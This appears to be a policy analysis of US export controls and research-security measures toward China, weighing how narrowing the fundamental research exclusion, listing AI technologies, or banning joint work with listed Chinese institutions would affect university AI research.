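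Some of the staff's evidence has little to do with the exclusion. They cite an estimate that China steals more than $600 billion of American intellectual property a year, and more than 2,000 FBI investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology. Theft is already illegal, and a company's trade secrets are not fundamental research. The staff make a better argument earlier in the review, where they quote Jeffrey Stoff, a former government China analyst, who found that many of the threats are "neither criminal in nature nor involve espionage". If much of the transfer is lawful, the FBI can't stop it, and Congress has to decide whether to change the law.

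The staff had one concrete case, which emerged in May 2022. NSF was indirectly funding research that involved a Chinese organisation on the Entity List. A senior NSF official said that the American grant-holder had defended the arrangement as legal because it was fundamental research. The staff understood that the organisation had taken part in China's persecution of the Uighurs, and they called the exclusion "more like a loophole". But the grant-holder's reading of the law matched BIS's stated view. The case shows that the exclusion can protect work with a partner the government has good reason to avoid, though not what the partner learned, if anything, or how often this happens.

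The historical part of the argument is weaker. Reagan's directive covered "basic and applied research" from the start, whereas the staff say that fundamental research originally meant mostly basic research and has since grown to include work on particular applications. The staff may be right that university research has moved closer to products since then, and in AI it plainly has, but that would be a reason for a new policy rather than for returning to an old one.

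Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, made the staff's argument most sharply. She argues that the chance of publishing research in the future shouldn't be enough to exempt it from controls today. This would be a radical change. Section 734.7 of the EAR, which the review mistakenly cites as the source of the exclusion, already exempts published information. Section 734.8 adds protection for the months or years before publication, when a doctoral student is reading code and watching training runs fail. If BIS protected only research that had already been published, section 734.8 would add almost nothing to section 734.7.

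The staff also complained that the government cannot see these exchanges, which is probably their strongest point. Nobody applies for a licence to talk about fundamental research, so BIS has no record of who learned what, and it can't tell whether the exclusion is doing much harm. But Congress could fix that by requiring universities to report certain collaborations, without requiring licences. The staff didn't explain why reporting wouldn't be enough.

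The review also describes China as "reportedly leading in 37 out of 44 critical technologies". The staff treated this as a reason for urgency, but it also weakens the case for controls on research, since a country that is behind gains less from keeping its own results at home and loses more if foreign scientists stop sharing theirs. JASON wanted NSF to ask who was ahead before it restricted a project. The committee's figure suggests that in many fields the answer would be China, which would count against a restriction.

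### The 2018 attempt to list AI

Both Heritage and the committee also accused BIS of controlling too few new technologies. The complaint goes back to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which required the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security and not yet controlled. Some members of Congress had wanted the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States to review joint ventures abroad as well, but Congress compromised and adopted this requirement instead.

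Under this scheme, an emerging technology is one that has never been on the Commerce Control List. A foundational technology is one that BIS once controlled, later moved to EAR99, and may need to control again. The Act also required officials to consider whether other countries were developing the same technology, whether controls would work, and how they would affect American research.

In November 2018 BIS published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which is a formal request for comments before an agency drafts a rule. The notice named 14 broad categories of technology that BIS might control. AI and machine learning was one of them, with 11 examples:

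- neural networks and deep learning
- evolutionary and genetic computation
- reinforcement learning
- computer vision
- expert systems, including teaching systems
- speech and audio processing
- natural language processing, such as machine translation
- planning, including scheduling and game playing
- audio and video manipulation, such as deepfakes
- AI cloud technologies
- AI chipsets

This list is close to a table of contents for an AI textbook. Controlling everything on it would have covered chess programs, spam filters, and most of what a computer science department taught its graduate students.

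Universities and companies replied with broadly similar objections. University groups wanted BIS to leave the fundamental research exclusion alone and control only narrow, well-described technologies with a clear security use. Companies said AI methods were available worldwide in published papers and free software, so an American control would mostly send customers and engineers elsewhere. Both groups had an interest in avoiding controls, but the claim about availability was easy to check and largely true for the methods on the list.

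BIS also said in the notice, though people tend to forget it, that it was not trying to extend its authority over things outside the EAR, such as fundamental research. So even if BIS had put all 11 items on the Commerce Control List, university research meant for publication would have stayed exempt.

The AI category led to very few controls. In January 2020 BIS controlled one kind of software that trains a neural network to pick out objects in satellite images and similar data. The control applied only to software that met several technical conditions, including having a graphical interface for selecting examples of the object, and it did not cover most image recognition. Five years later, BIS introduced the short-lived control on model weights.

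Published totals for emerging technologies as a whole seem to conflict. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and security, reported that as of March 2021 the Commerce Department hadn't identified a single technology under the Act. Project 2025 put the total at "just over 40" two years later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found no controls on foundational technologies and some on emerging ones. Nearly all of those had come through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, including Russia, that agrees on export controls by consensus. The most likely explanation is that BIS counted controls it was adopting through Wassenaar anyway, and the AI commission did not.

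BIS was also short of technical advice. The AI commission noted that an outside panel of about 20 experts, meant to advise BIS on emerging technologies, held no meetings between June 2018 and May 2020. That was when BIS should have been turning the comments into rules. The House committee instead blamed BIS's culture, arguing that an office inside the Commerce Department would always lean towards exports. Both explanations could be true, but the AI category could have failed without either, because even a well-staffed and hawkish BIS would have struggled to write a useful control on reinforcement learning.

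The committee and JASON disagree most clearly about timing. The committee's staff wrote that Congress meant BIS to control new technologies before the government understood them, and to lift the controls later if the risks proved manageable. JASON advised waiting until a technology was fairly mature. AI fits neither approach well. A new training method can be in a product within months, so waiting for maturity may mean waiting too long. But nobody could say in 2018 which of the 11 items would matter most, and if BIS had controlled them all, it would have restricted much harmless work for years to catch the part that led to today's language models.

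### What two commissions advised

The AI commission finished its work in March 2021. It took the threat from China seriously and wanted tougher measures in several areas, so its advice on research carries some weight with people who distrust universities on the subject. In its *Blueprint for Action* on technology protection, the commission judged that export controls on AI algorithms would probably not work, because so many people already had the algorithms and companies used them commercially. It recommended controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, which only a few friendly countries produced.

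The commission drafted an executive order with a test for export controls on technologies like AI. Under the test, a control should target a choke point, where it would hurt a competitor's military capabilities more than American industry. It should have a clear strategic aim and take account of how long the competitor would need to develop its own version. The government should coordinate the control with any allies that can make the same technology. A control on the doctoral student's project on cheaper training would fail this test badly, because many groups in many countries, including China, work on the problem, and the results will be public anyway.

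On fundamental research, the commission wanted the State Department to promote the principles of NSDD-189 abroad. It didn't ask for a narrower definition. It preferred to deal with particular people and institutions:

- The government would specially review visa applications from graduate students and researchers with ties to foreign military or intelligence research institutions, and would bar applicants who hid such ties.
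- The Director of National Intelligence would run a public database of organisations with a record of improper technology transfer, and organisations could appeal against being in it.
- Agencies would encourage universities to improve their computer security, which the commission called "perhaps the most important and actionable layer" of protection for American research.

The commission gave a reason specific to AI for the last of these. A thief who copies a trained model has more or less the finished product, while someone who steals a paper on jet engines still has to build the engine.

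The claim that AI algorithms are widely available is less true of the best methods than it was in 2021, when the leading AI companies still published many of their methods. Those companies have since become much more secretive. The claim remains true of university research that qualifies for the exclusion, because the researchers intend to publish it.

The other commission, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), has advised Congress since 2000 and generally takes a hard line on China, so its annual reports are an obvious place to look for strong support in Washington for rewriting the exclusion. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) contains 28 recommendations. One would merge BIS with the offices that run sanctions and other controls. Another would have BIS track advanced chips, let Chinese customers rent the most powerful ones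 through the cloud but not buy them, and replace the "presumption of denial" for certain licence applications with a firmer "policy of denial". Neither mentions fundamental research. One recommendation on technology competition with China is classified and may address research.

The commission even recommended more openness in quantum computing, although it thought the technology could give an irreversible advantage to the first country to master it. It wanted a new institute for quantum software to coordinate an open source ecosystem.

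The 2026 report came out on 18 November. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), it contains 30 recommendations, and its main themes are AI, chips and data security. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has ten chapters, including one on China's ambitions in AI "from Wafer to Weights", but none is about university research. The exclusion does not seem to have been a priority for the commission in either year.

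### One project under the rules

Suppose BIS confines the exclusion to basic research anyway, and decides that the Chinese doctoral student's project on cheaper training is applied research. Whether the student needs a licence then depends on two steps.

**Is the technology subject to the EAR?** The group's earlier papers and any code it has released are still exempt, because section 734.7 separately exempts published information. That section also covers a manuscript that the authors send to a journal or to foreign co-authors with the intention of publishing it. But the unreleased code, the logs of failed runs and the supervisor's explanations would lose their protection. These contain much of the tacit knowledge that worries the exclusion's critics, so at this step the new definition has the effect its supporters want.

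Mayer Brown says that without the exclusion, whether a particular release needs a licence would depend on the nature of the technology, the recipient's nationality and institutional affiliation, and how the recipient will use it. The university's compliance office would have to check all of these.

The lab would first look for the technology on the Commerce Control List. The list has entries for advanced chips and the technology to develop and produce them. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule extended licence requirements for advanced computing items, with related software and technology, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. But technology for making a chip is different from a method for training a model on one. No entry covers language-model training in general, so the lab's code and know-how would be EAR99, which a Chinese national can normally receive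 without a licence.

The office would then check the student against the Entity List and similar lists. Having studied at a listed Chinese university doesn't make someone a listed party. A visiting scholar still employed by such a university would be a harder case, because BIS might treat the scholar as receiving the technology on the employer's behalf.

Finally, the office would consider the end use. BIS requires a licence even for EAR99 items if the exporter knows that they are for certain purposes, such as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its separate rule on military users in China did not apply to EAR99 items when the House Foreign Affairs Committee reviewed it. The supervisor knows of no forbidden use and expects the student to write a thesis.

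So the student needs no licence, and the new definition doesn't stop the transfer. The university still has to classify the technology, screen the student and keep records, and it would have to do the same for hundreds of other projects. Some supervisors might avoid this work by quietly not taking Chinese students, which BIS would not have required.

Adding AI to the list without changing the exclusion would achieve just as little in this lab. The table shows the student's position, assuming the research is meant for publication and neither the student nor the end use is restricted.

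| | Training methods not on the control list | Training methods on the control list for China |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclusion as it is now** | No licence | No licence, because the research is outside the EAR |
| **Exclusion limited to basic research** | No licence, because the technology is EAR99 | Licence needed for unpublished code and know-how |

If Congress narrowed the definition because of AI, the change could mainly affect engineers in other fields. Some chip technology is already on the list, so a group designing processors might need licences for its Chinese members as soon as it lost the exclusion. The same goes for parts of aerospace and materials science.

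The committee's proposal would also affect AI research if the partner were on the Entity List, even without any new control on AI. Licence requirements for listed organisations often cover EAR99 technology, so the American researcher in the NSF case would have needed permission to share unpublished results. But BIS could get the same result by changing its view that the Entity List doesn't apply to fundamental research, or Congress could restrict those partnerships directly. Neither would require a new definition for everyone else.

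Once the know-how is subject to the EAR, a student who goes home would normally also need a licence to pass it to a listed Chinese company. In theory, the narrower definition would therefore cover a graduate who joins such a company and explains the lab's unpublished techniques to new colleagues, but BIS would have almost no way of finding out. The committee's staff found that between 2016 and 2021 American officers carried out an average of 55 end-use checks a year in China, against roughly 4,000 active licences. Those checks usually concern items that an inspector can ask to see, unlike know-how.

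### What a combined rule would do

Heritage and the committee's staff did not propose a new definition on its own. Both also wanted BIS to list more emerging technologies and refuse more licences. In 2020, according to the staff, BIS denied less than 1 per cent of applications to release controlled technology to Chinese nationals. At that rate, even the case in the bottom right-hand corner of the table would usually end with a licence after a delay. The staff recommended a policy of denial for anything going to China that BIS controls for national security reasons. If BIS adopted the whole package and listed AI training methods on those grounds, either the student would have to leave the project or the group would have to publish everything before the student saw it.

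BIS would still have to write the entry on the control list, and the 2018 notice shows how hard that is. A broad entry such as "natural language processing" would cover work by linguists and medical researchers. BIS could instead use a measurable threshold, as it did in the rescinded control on model weights, which applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. That is far more than a university lab can afford, so a similar threshold for training methods would affect companies but almost no universities. BIS could set the threshold much lower, but researchers often test methods for cheaper training on quite small models, and a threshold low enough to cover those experiments would also cover a large share of ordinary machine learning research.

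## The House Select Committee's evidence from joint papers

The calls to rewrite the export rules came with little evidence about what leaves American university laboratories. Another House committee has tried to provide some by counting joint papers. In September 2024 the Republican majority staff of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and of the House Education and the Workforce Committee reported in *CCP on the Quad* that they had found thousands of papers that acknowledged American defence funding and had an author at a Chinese institution. The Select Committee has since made similar counts for other agencies and uses them to argue that the government leaves too much research unrestricted.

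### How the staff counted papers

Scientific papers usually list the authors' employers and the funders of the work. OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly papers, records both, so anyone can search it for papers with a US government funder and an author in China. The staff ran such searches for 2014 to 2024, focusing on the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which fund research in the hope of better weapons and intelligence.

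The committee's staff found 8,829 papers with defence funding and another 185 with intelligence funding. More than 2,000 of the defence-funded papers had co-authors in what the staff call China's defence research and industrial base. The yearly number had fallen since 2018, though the staff expected more than 500 in 2024. Across the US government, they counted more than 70,000 papers over the period.

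About 8 per cent of the defence-funded papers, or 695, were on AI and autonomy. The largest categories were advanced materials, with 2,194 papers, and biology and biotechnology, with 1,759. The staff wrote that the "vast majority" of the papers were advanced research in dual-use, critical and emerging technologies, but this follows largely from how they sorted them. The counts for the 16 "strategic technologies" in their chart add up to all 8,829 papers, so every paper went into one of them, and there was no category for research that doesn't matter to security. The staff counted few papers on the topics closest to weapons, with 73 on directed energy, 17 on hypersonics, and 31 on nuclear and high energy physics, a label that also includes particle physics. Some papers look military, such as one on tracking underwater targets and another on explosives and rocket fuels.

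China's "defence research and industrial base" is also a broad term. It includes the army's own institutions, the "Seven Sons of National Defense" (universities that work closely with the arms industry), and about 60 universities that China's defence-industry regulator helps to supervise, among them Tsinghua and Peking, two of the country's most prestigious. A paper written with a weapons laboratory could therefore count the same as a paper on translation software written with a Tsinghua linguist.

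The totals vary a good deal between counts. The staff cite a Naval Criminal Investigative Service survey of grants from three military research offices between 2019 and 2024 that found more than 2,500 joint papers with the defence base. That is hard to reconcile with the staff's own figure of "more than 2,000" for the whole department over a decade. The investigators may have used a wider definition or had better records.

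*Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, added a count of papers from June 2023 to June 2025. The committee found about 1,400 papers that acknowledged Defense Department support and involved Chinese institutions. Over 700 of them involved institutions in China's defence base, though the committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), put that number at about 800. The committee's chairman, Moolenaar, later gave the total as about 2,400. A later search might explain the difference.

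According to the press release, the projects totaled more than $2.5 billion. That is nearly $1.8 million for each of the 1,400 papers, so the committee seems to have counted the full value of the grants, most of which probably paid for other work.

None of these counts has a baseline. The staff don't say how many papers the Defense Department funded altogether, or how many had British or Japanese co-authors, so readers can't tell whether 8,829 is a large share, or whether Americans work with Chinese colleagues more than China's research output would lead one to expect. The same is true of the 695 AI papers, about 70 a year. The staff complained that the government's databases are so poor that it is "almost impossible to even assess the scale of the problem".

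### What a joint paper proves

Universities and advocacy groups have told the committee that co-authorship isn't the same as collaboration. The committee replied in 2026, in Appendix A of its report on NASA-funded research, *Research Security for America's Future in Space*. It accepted that some co-authors run experiments together for years while others supply a single piece of analysis. But it argued that every genuine co-author contributes intellectually to the work, and that much of the exchange happens before publication. It also argued that someone who contributed nothing shouldn't be named on the paper, and that their university shouldn't count the paper among its achievements. Some researchers say that colleagues added their names without asking, and the committee replied that they should have the paper corrected.

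The committee points out that federal agents use joint papers to find undisclosed foreign jobs, and have cited such papers when applying for search warrants. This shows that co-authorship can be a useful lead, but not that a given paper transferred anything sensitive. A search warrant only requires a good reason to look, and investigators still have to find out what each person did. Dates can also mislead, because a paper may appear years after the work, when an author has moved to a different institution.

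The House Select Committee on the CCP has better evidence about some individuals. In October 2026, it published *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) along with more than 700 pages of records from NSF's inspector general. The records, which include employment and financial documents, describe researchers who hid Chinese appointments, salaries and talent programme contracts. They support strict disclosure rules like those JASON recommended in 2019, but are weaker evidence on whether open research gave China technology it would otherwise have lacked.

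Reviewing the papers can also reduce a count considerably. For the NASA report, the committee searched Dimensions, a commercial database, for papers from the past decade that mentioned NASA and had authors in both the United States and China. It found more than 2,000. Some of the authors had only used NASA's public data, and after review the committee identified "hundreds" of actual or possible breaches of a law that limits NASA's work with China.

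That search excluded papers with more than 25 authors or from more than two countries. The committee explains in Appendix A that analysts should ignore "hyper-coauthorship", as in particle physics, where two people on a very long author list may never have dealt with each other. The 2024 search that produced the figure of 70,000 had no such limit, so that total probably includes many papers the committee would now exclude.

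### The AI scientist who moved to Beijing

The 2024 staff report also has six case studies, one of them on AI. The staff call its subject "Researcher 2", but the details match Song-Chun Zhu of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024) had already named him as the subject of a House inquiry.

Zhu taught at UCLA from 2002 to 2020 and ran a computer vision and robotics centre there. Over three decades he received at least $30 million in federal grants, and his defence-funded work included robots for intelligence and surveillance. According to the staff, he also joined several Chinese talent programmes and in 2004 founded an institute near Wuhan, which later took on a project under a state technology programme. In 2017 he started an AI company in Los Angeles, drawing on what he had learned under an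 NSF grant, and soon moved it to China. It grew to more than 200 people and filed patents, including some on recognising facial expressions and re-identifying pedestrians in images and video.

Zhu moved in 2020, taking chairs at Tsinghua and Peking. He also began training doctoral students at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, which is on the Entity List. He founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a state-backed institute that aims to build AI with broad, human-like abilities. BIGAI hired more than 30 scientists educated at leading American and British universities, many of them from his old centre. The committee's staff found at least seven recent papers with BIGAI authors and American military funding.

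UCLA told the committee that Zhu went on unpaid leave in November 2020, received no outside research money through the university after that, and retired in October 2022. The lawmakers in the earlier inquiry said $1.2 million of the defence money came after his move. As McKenzie reports, the Defense Department replied that many researchers had worked under the grants, and defended international collaboration. NSF said it learned of the risks only towards the end of his funding.

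The Guardian's profile of Zhu, *‘I have to do it’* (2025), also covers his departure. According to NDTV's summary of the profile, US-China tension and official scrutiny had made it harder for him to collaborate and raise money in America, while China offered him ample resources.

The case is good evidence that expertise moves when people do, but weaker evidence about the exclusion, because the staff don't identify any unpublished method that Zhu took with him. After thirty years, it would also be hard to say which part of a professor's knowledge came from which grant. The staff also distinguish BIGAI's approach, which they translate as "small data, big task", from that of Western companies, so BIGAI isn't simply repeating what American laboratories do.

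A narrower exclusion might have made some of Zhu's earlier joint projects harder, but it could hardly have stopped him from emigrating. The staff recommend restricting researchers from later working with high-risk institutions on the subject of their grants. One penalty would be the loss of future federal funding, which would matter little to someone who has left the United States for good.

### Know-how that isn't in the paper

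The staff accept that NSDD-189 is right for most fields but object to applying it to sensitive technologies. As they describe the policy, the government sees no reason to restrict work whose results will be public. They argue that researchers also learn a great deal that never reaches the paper, and that this tacit knowledge often turns a finding into a working technology. Government funding for a research group therefore pays for expertise as well as articles.

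Defenders of openness have a simple reply. If the results are going to appear in a journal, China can read the journal, so limits on collaboration achieve nothing. The committee answers this in Appendix A by listing what a paper leaves out:

- experiments that failed, and why
- how the researchers tuned parameters and prepared the data
- workarounds, laboratory techniques and informal conversations
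- the reasoning that led to the final result

A partner in the project can learn all of this and sees the results before anyone else. The partner can then repeat or extend the work with less time, money and guesswork. This seems right, and it answers the claim that limits on collaboration are futile. The savings will vary by project, and the committee doesn't try to measure them.

The committee's supporting arguments are weaker. It says the Chinese state is unusually quick to put published research to military use. That may be true, but it would be a reason to restrict publication, since banning joint work doesn't stop anyone from reading journals. The committee also says that open research sometimes leads to classified weapons programmes, and that by then the foreign partners already know the basics. But NSDD-189 already lets an agency classify such a project at the start, if the agency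 can tell that early which projects will matter.

The committee also asks why Chinese institutions pursue joint projects so eagerly if they gain nothing beyond the published paper. The institutions presumably do gain something more, although it may be prestige as well as know-how. By the same reasoning, the Americans who work with them must gain something too.

*Fox in the Henhouse* contains the best direct evidence of a benefit to China. The committee obtained documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a government body, about a 12-year partnership with an American professor who had worked on defence-funded research. The Chinese authors credited the partnership with helping their country develop materials for advanced weapons and narrow its technological gap. This evidence is unusual because the recipients themselves describe what they gained. They may have exaggerated,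 as institutions do when they praise their own projects. The partnership also concerned advanced materials, a field where hands-on laboratory skill matters a lot.

The committee's other well-known example comes from Duke University, where an Air Force-funded laboratory built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves in 2006. A Chinese doctoral student encouraged the group to work with a laboratory in China, and allegedly passed on proprietary research without Duke's knowledge. In 2018 Chinese state media reported mass production of related stealth materials, which the committee thinks are probably for the J-20 fighter. JASON had used the failure of large cloaks to argue for leaving early research alone. Both accounts could be true, since a material can fail as a cloak and still help hide an aircraft from radar. But the exclusion never allowed the student to pass on proprietary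 research, so the case is as much about alleged theft as about openness.

A student in a laboratory sees far more of its work than a co-author on another continent. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *From Ph.D. to PLA* (People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces), also from September 2025, is about such students. The committee asked six universities about their Chinese students and found that all six had some from universities with defence links. At one university, federal grants or contracts paid 402 of the 1,139 Chinese graduate students who held staff appointments, about half of them in engineering.

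Lawyers for one of the six replied that all its funding from national security agencies was for research "deemed fundamental or open". The committee answered that the label refers only to the intention to publish and does not make research harmless. That is correct, though defenders of the exclusion sometimes write as if it weren't. But the committee's figures show only who was in the laboratories and where they had studied before. Judging the loss also requires knowing how many went home, what work they did there, and what they knew that their new colleagues didn't.

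### Joint research with Entity List universities

The staff also argue that the present policy is inconsistent. They cite Tianjin University, which is on the Entity List. It is illegal to send the university certain technologies without a licence, yet an American professor may work with its engineers to develop something more advanced, and may use federal money to do it, as long as the work is fundamental research. The staff say that this defeats the purpose of the listing and lends the university respectability.

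The rule is less strange than it sounds, because the exclusion covers only what arises from the joint research, and Tianjin could read the published results in any case. The policy therefore undermines the Entity List only to the extent that the collaboration also passes on know-how that isn't in those results, so the case against it on those grounds depends heavily on the argument about tacit knowledge. Separately, a government could reasonably refuse to pay for joint work with a weapons institute because of the association, even if the institute learned nothing from it.

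NSDD-189 probably doesn't prevent such a refusal. The staff describe the directive as allowing restrictions only where classified information is involved, and leave out its exception for restrictions set by statute. A law against federally funded work with particular Chinese institutions, which the staff recommend, would arguably fall under that exception.

### Who learns more

Some defenders of collaboration argue that the United States gains more from it than China does. The committee replies in Appendix A that this is "an assertion rather than an empirically established fact". It wants these defenders to show what the Chinese partner contributed, why nobody in America or an allied country could have provided it, and whether it led to a product or a military capability. It would put the burden of proof on those who want to keep working with China's defence institutions.

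This demand is reasonable for some partners. The Navy's investigators counted 85 collaborations with China's main nuclear weapons complex, and it is hard to think of a scientific benefit that would justify many of them. But if agencies applied the same test to work such as a computer vision paper written with Tsinghua, hardly any joint research would pass. Most fundamental research never leads to a particular product, and scientists can rarely prove that no one else could have helped them.

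The committee's evidence of harm would often fail such a strict test. In 2024 the staff wrote that the research in some joint papers "could be fueling" China's military progress, and that defence-funded work "has likely been used" to strengthen its forces. Their AI case study follows one man's career and does not connect any of the 695 AI papers to a Chinese weapon.

The staff also argue that China gains more because it is more closed. They cite a survey of over 500 foreign scholars who study China, in which 26 per cent had been refused access to Chinese archives. The experience of China scholars is weak evidence of what an American computer scientist learns from a joint project, and nobody in this dispute has good figures on that.

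Tacit knowledge can also be a reason for openness. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute worries about the tacit knowledge that leaves with researchers, such as a sense of which questions are worth asking. She adds that the United States may eventually lose more because fewer top Chinese students are coming. If the most valuable knowledge is in people's heads, a country has good reason to attract those people and persuade them to stay, but the Select Committee mostly considers the ones who leave.

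### How much tacit knowledge matters in AI

Published papers carry more of the know-how in AI than in most kinds of engineering. Someone who reads a paper about a new alloy still has to learn how to make it. AI researchers often release their code, and sometimes the trained model's weights. Anyone who downloads both can run, test and adapt the model without meeting the authors. The code usually includes the final settings and some of the data preparation, which are on the committee's list of things that papers leave out.

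Releasing the weights and code still leaves some know-how in the lab. The weights don't show how to train a better model, and the code is normally the version that worked, without the failed attempts. The Chinese doctoral student in the lab that works on cheaper training has seen those attempts and knows which ideas to avoid. That knowledge might save a company a fair amount of expensive computing. But methods that work on a small university model often stop working on a very large one, and then the student's knowledge would be worth much less.

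China's recent progress suggests that other channels matter more. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of this apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A company can extract them by asking an American model many questions and training its own model on the answers, which requires access to the American model but no co-author or former student. The Homeland Security Committee also found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download, perform close to the frontier and are already widely used in the American economy. Chinese engineers evidently know how to build and run strong models, so they probably have only a modest amount left to learn from a typical university laboratory.

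Early access is a more serious concern. In testimony to the Select Committee in April 2026, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A partner who sees an important result three months before publication has made up a good part of that gap. But early access matters only for results good enough to improve the leading models. Most people with hands-on experience of training those models work for companies, and very few of them will appear in a search for federally funded papers.

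## Bans on working with listed Chinese institutions

Congress can also attach conditions to federal money that rule out certain Chinese partners, without changing the export rules. The Select Committee favours this approach, and in 2026 it reported on the oldest example, a ban at NASA.

### How the NASA ban works

The Wolf Amendment bars NASA and the White House science office from spending federal money on bilateral work with China or a Chinese-owned company. Frank Wolf, a Virginia congressman who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, wrote it in 2011, and Congress has renewed it every year since. Congress can authorise an exception, and an activity can also go ahead if the FBI certifies that it poses no risk to national security. The ban also applies to university researchers with NASA grants, whatever their subject.

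Much depends on how NASA interprets "bilateral", which it has explained in public guidance since at least 2013. *Research Security for America's Future in Space* summarises that guidance. If every author of a paper works at an American or a Chinese institution, NASA treats the paper as bilateral, even if no money changed hands. If one author works in France, for example, NASA may treat it as multilateral and allow it. Researchers may attend large international conferences in China and use public Chinese data, but they may not sign an agreement with a Chinese organisation to obtain data.

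The exception for multilateral work makes little sense as a way of protecting know-how, because the Chinese partner learns just as much when a French colleague is also on the paper. But it lets NASA take part in international projects that happen to include China.

NASA applies the ban according to where people work, so a Chinese citizen with no affiliation with a Chinese state institution may work on a NASA grant. The Chinese doctoral student in the earlier example could join a NASA project, see all the unpublished work, and take a job in Beijing after graduating. The student's supervisor, however, could not use the grant to write a paper about tides with an astronomer who already works there. If the main worry is tacit knowledge, the rule restricts the wrong person. But a ban by nationality would exclude many people who intend to stay in the United States, and a university can check someone's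 employer much more easily than their plans.

### What the committee found at NASA

NASA told the committee that it had fewer than 50 certifications under the amendment, including those for conferences and meetings, while the committee counted hundreds of papers that may have breached it. One certification could cover several papers, and the committee hasn't proved that every paper on its list broke the law. Even so, NASA seems unlikely to have applied the ban consistently.

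Some of the papers were on AI. One from 2026, on reinforcement learning, had authors at Baylor University in Texas and at two universities in Jiangsu province, China. Another, on robot swarms, came from Marshall University and Peking University. Others were on tides and air pollution, where the security risk is harder to see. An employee at NASA headquarters co-wrote a paper on satellite images with a researcher at the University of Hong Kong.

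The clearest case concerns a NASA grant to Arizona State University, which repeatedly certified that the project involved no collaboration with China. A Stanford professor on the project held a position at an institute that belongs to China's main nuclear weapons complex, and had not told NASA about it. Arizona State then listed a 2024 paper with Chinese co-authors as a product of the grant in a routine progress report to NASA, but no one at NASA seems to have compared the paper with the certifications. After two congressional chairmen wrote to ask about the matter, NASA reviewed it and concluded that several of the certifications appeared to be false.

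The ban was fairly clear and easy to check against public records, but it went largely unenforced for years because NASA relied on universities' promises. Penalties were available, and the University of Delaware settled a civil case in 2024 over a professor's undisclosed Chinese affiliations on a NASA grant. But NASA lacked staff who read the papers. It has since set up a research security office, which the committee praised.

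Some cases would remain unclear even with more checking. The committee found postdoctoral researchers at Texas A&M University who also listed Chinese institutions as employers, and a paper that American researchers wrote with colleagues at a Ningbo campus that a British university helps to run. In another case, American and Chinese researchers had used public satellite data from Japan, which raised the question of whether the data made the project multilateral. The committee wants NASA to publish answers to such questions.

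Enforcement also depends on what researchers disclose in their papers. The committee could find these papers because the authors named both NASA and their Chinese colleagues. If the penalties became severe, some researchers might leave out one or the other. The committee proposes that every paper should list the number of the grant that funded it, which would help more with careless authors than with dishonest ones. It also wants a national centre to do the checking for all agencies, funded by a fee of 0.1 to 0.4 per cent on research awards, or $1,000 to $4,000 on a grant of $1 million.

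None of this evidence shows whether the Wolf Amendment has kept anything useful from China. The committee counted breaches of the ban, and a breach involving a paper on tides may not have harmed the United States.

### Attempts to extend the ban

The Select Committee has wanted wider restrictions since at least December 2023, when it adopted a bipartisan set of recommendations. *CCP Committee Proposes Research Security and Tech Development Initiatives* (Taylor, 2023) lists two that concern research partners. One would prohibit American organisations from doing research with Chinese bodies involved in military research. The other would require an export licence for joint research on critical and emerging technologies with an organisation from an adversary country, if the American institution planned to use an export-controlled item with "a clear and distinct national security nexus".

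The second recommendation partly repeats existing law, since the exclusion has never covered controlled inputs. But it would also require a licence whenever a project used a controlled item, even if the partner never saw it. An AI group that trained a joint model on advanced processors might then need a licence, although the processors never left its building and the group published the model.

The committee can't advance legislation itself, so its members have had to work through other committees. The table compares the main measures.

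| Measure | Who is covered | Which partners | Which subjects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wolf Amendment** (2011) | NASA, the White House science office and NASA-funded researchers | China and Chinese-owned companies, in bilateral work | All | In force |
| **Select Committee recommendations** (2023) | American research institutions | Chinese military research bodies; for licences, any organisation from an adversary country | All for the ban; critical and emerging technologies for licences | Recommendations only |
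| **Pentagon funding rules** | Universities and researchers with Pentagon money | Institutions on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list and, under its risk matrix, other government lists | All fundamental research | In force |
| **Protecting American Research and Talent Act** (H.R. 5253, S. 2755) | Universities with federal money | Chinese universities that do defence research, and bodies identified under Section 1286 | All fundamental research | Introduced September 2025; not enacted by March 2026 |
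| **SAFE Research Act** | Applicants to every federal research agency, with a five-year look-back | "Hostile foreign entities" | All | Left out of the 2026 defence act |
| **Researcher-tracking amendment** | Universities with Pentagon money, and their researchers after they leave | Designated foreign entities of concern | Research relating to items under dual-use export controls | Not enacted |
| **SIRA Act** (S. 4525, H.R. 8901) | Anyone working under a federal research award | Organisations on a dozen or so government lists, and people associated with them | All | Introduced May 2026; not passed by mid-October |
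| **NSF policy** | Researchers with NSF money | Institutions on government restricted lists | All | Announced July 2026; subject to public comment |

Only the 2023 licence proposal and the tracking amendment are limited by subject. The other proposals would treat a joint paper on language models the same as one on soil. Congress would not have to define AI, which is where BIS got stuck in 2018, but agencies would spend much of their effort on research that nobody is worried about.

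Mayer Brown explains that the tracking amendment would also have applied to lead researchers and their team members, who would themselves have had to keep reporting for a set period after leaving the university. It comes closest to addressing the student who goes home with unpublished know-how, though it is hard to see how the Commerce Department would enforce the requirement on someone in Beijing.

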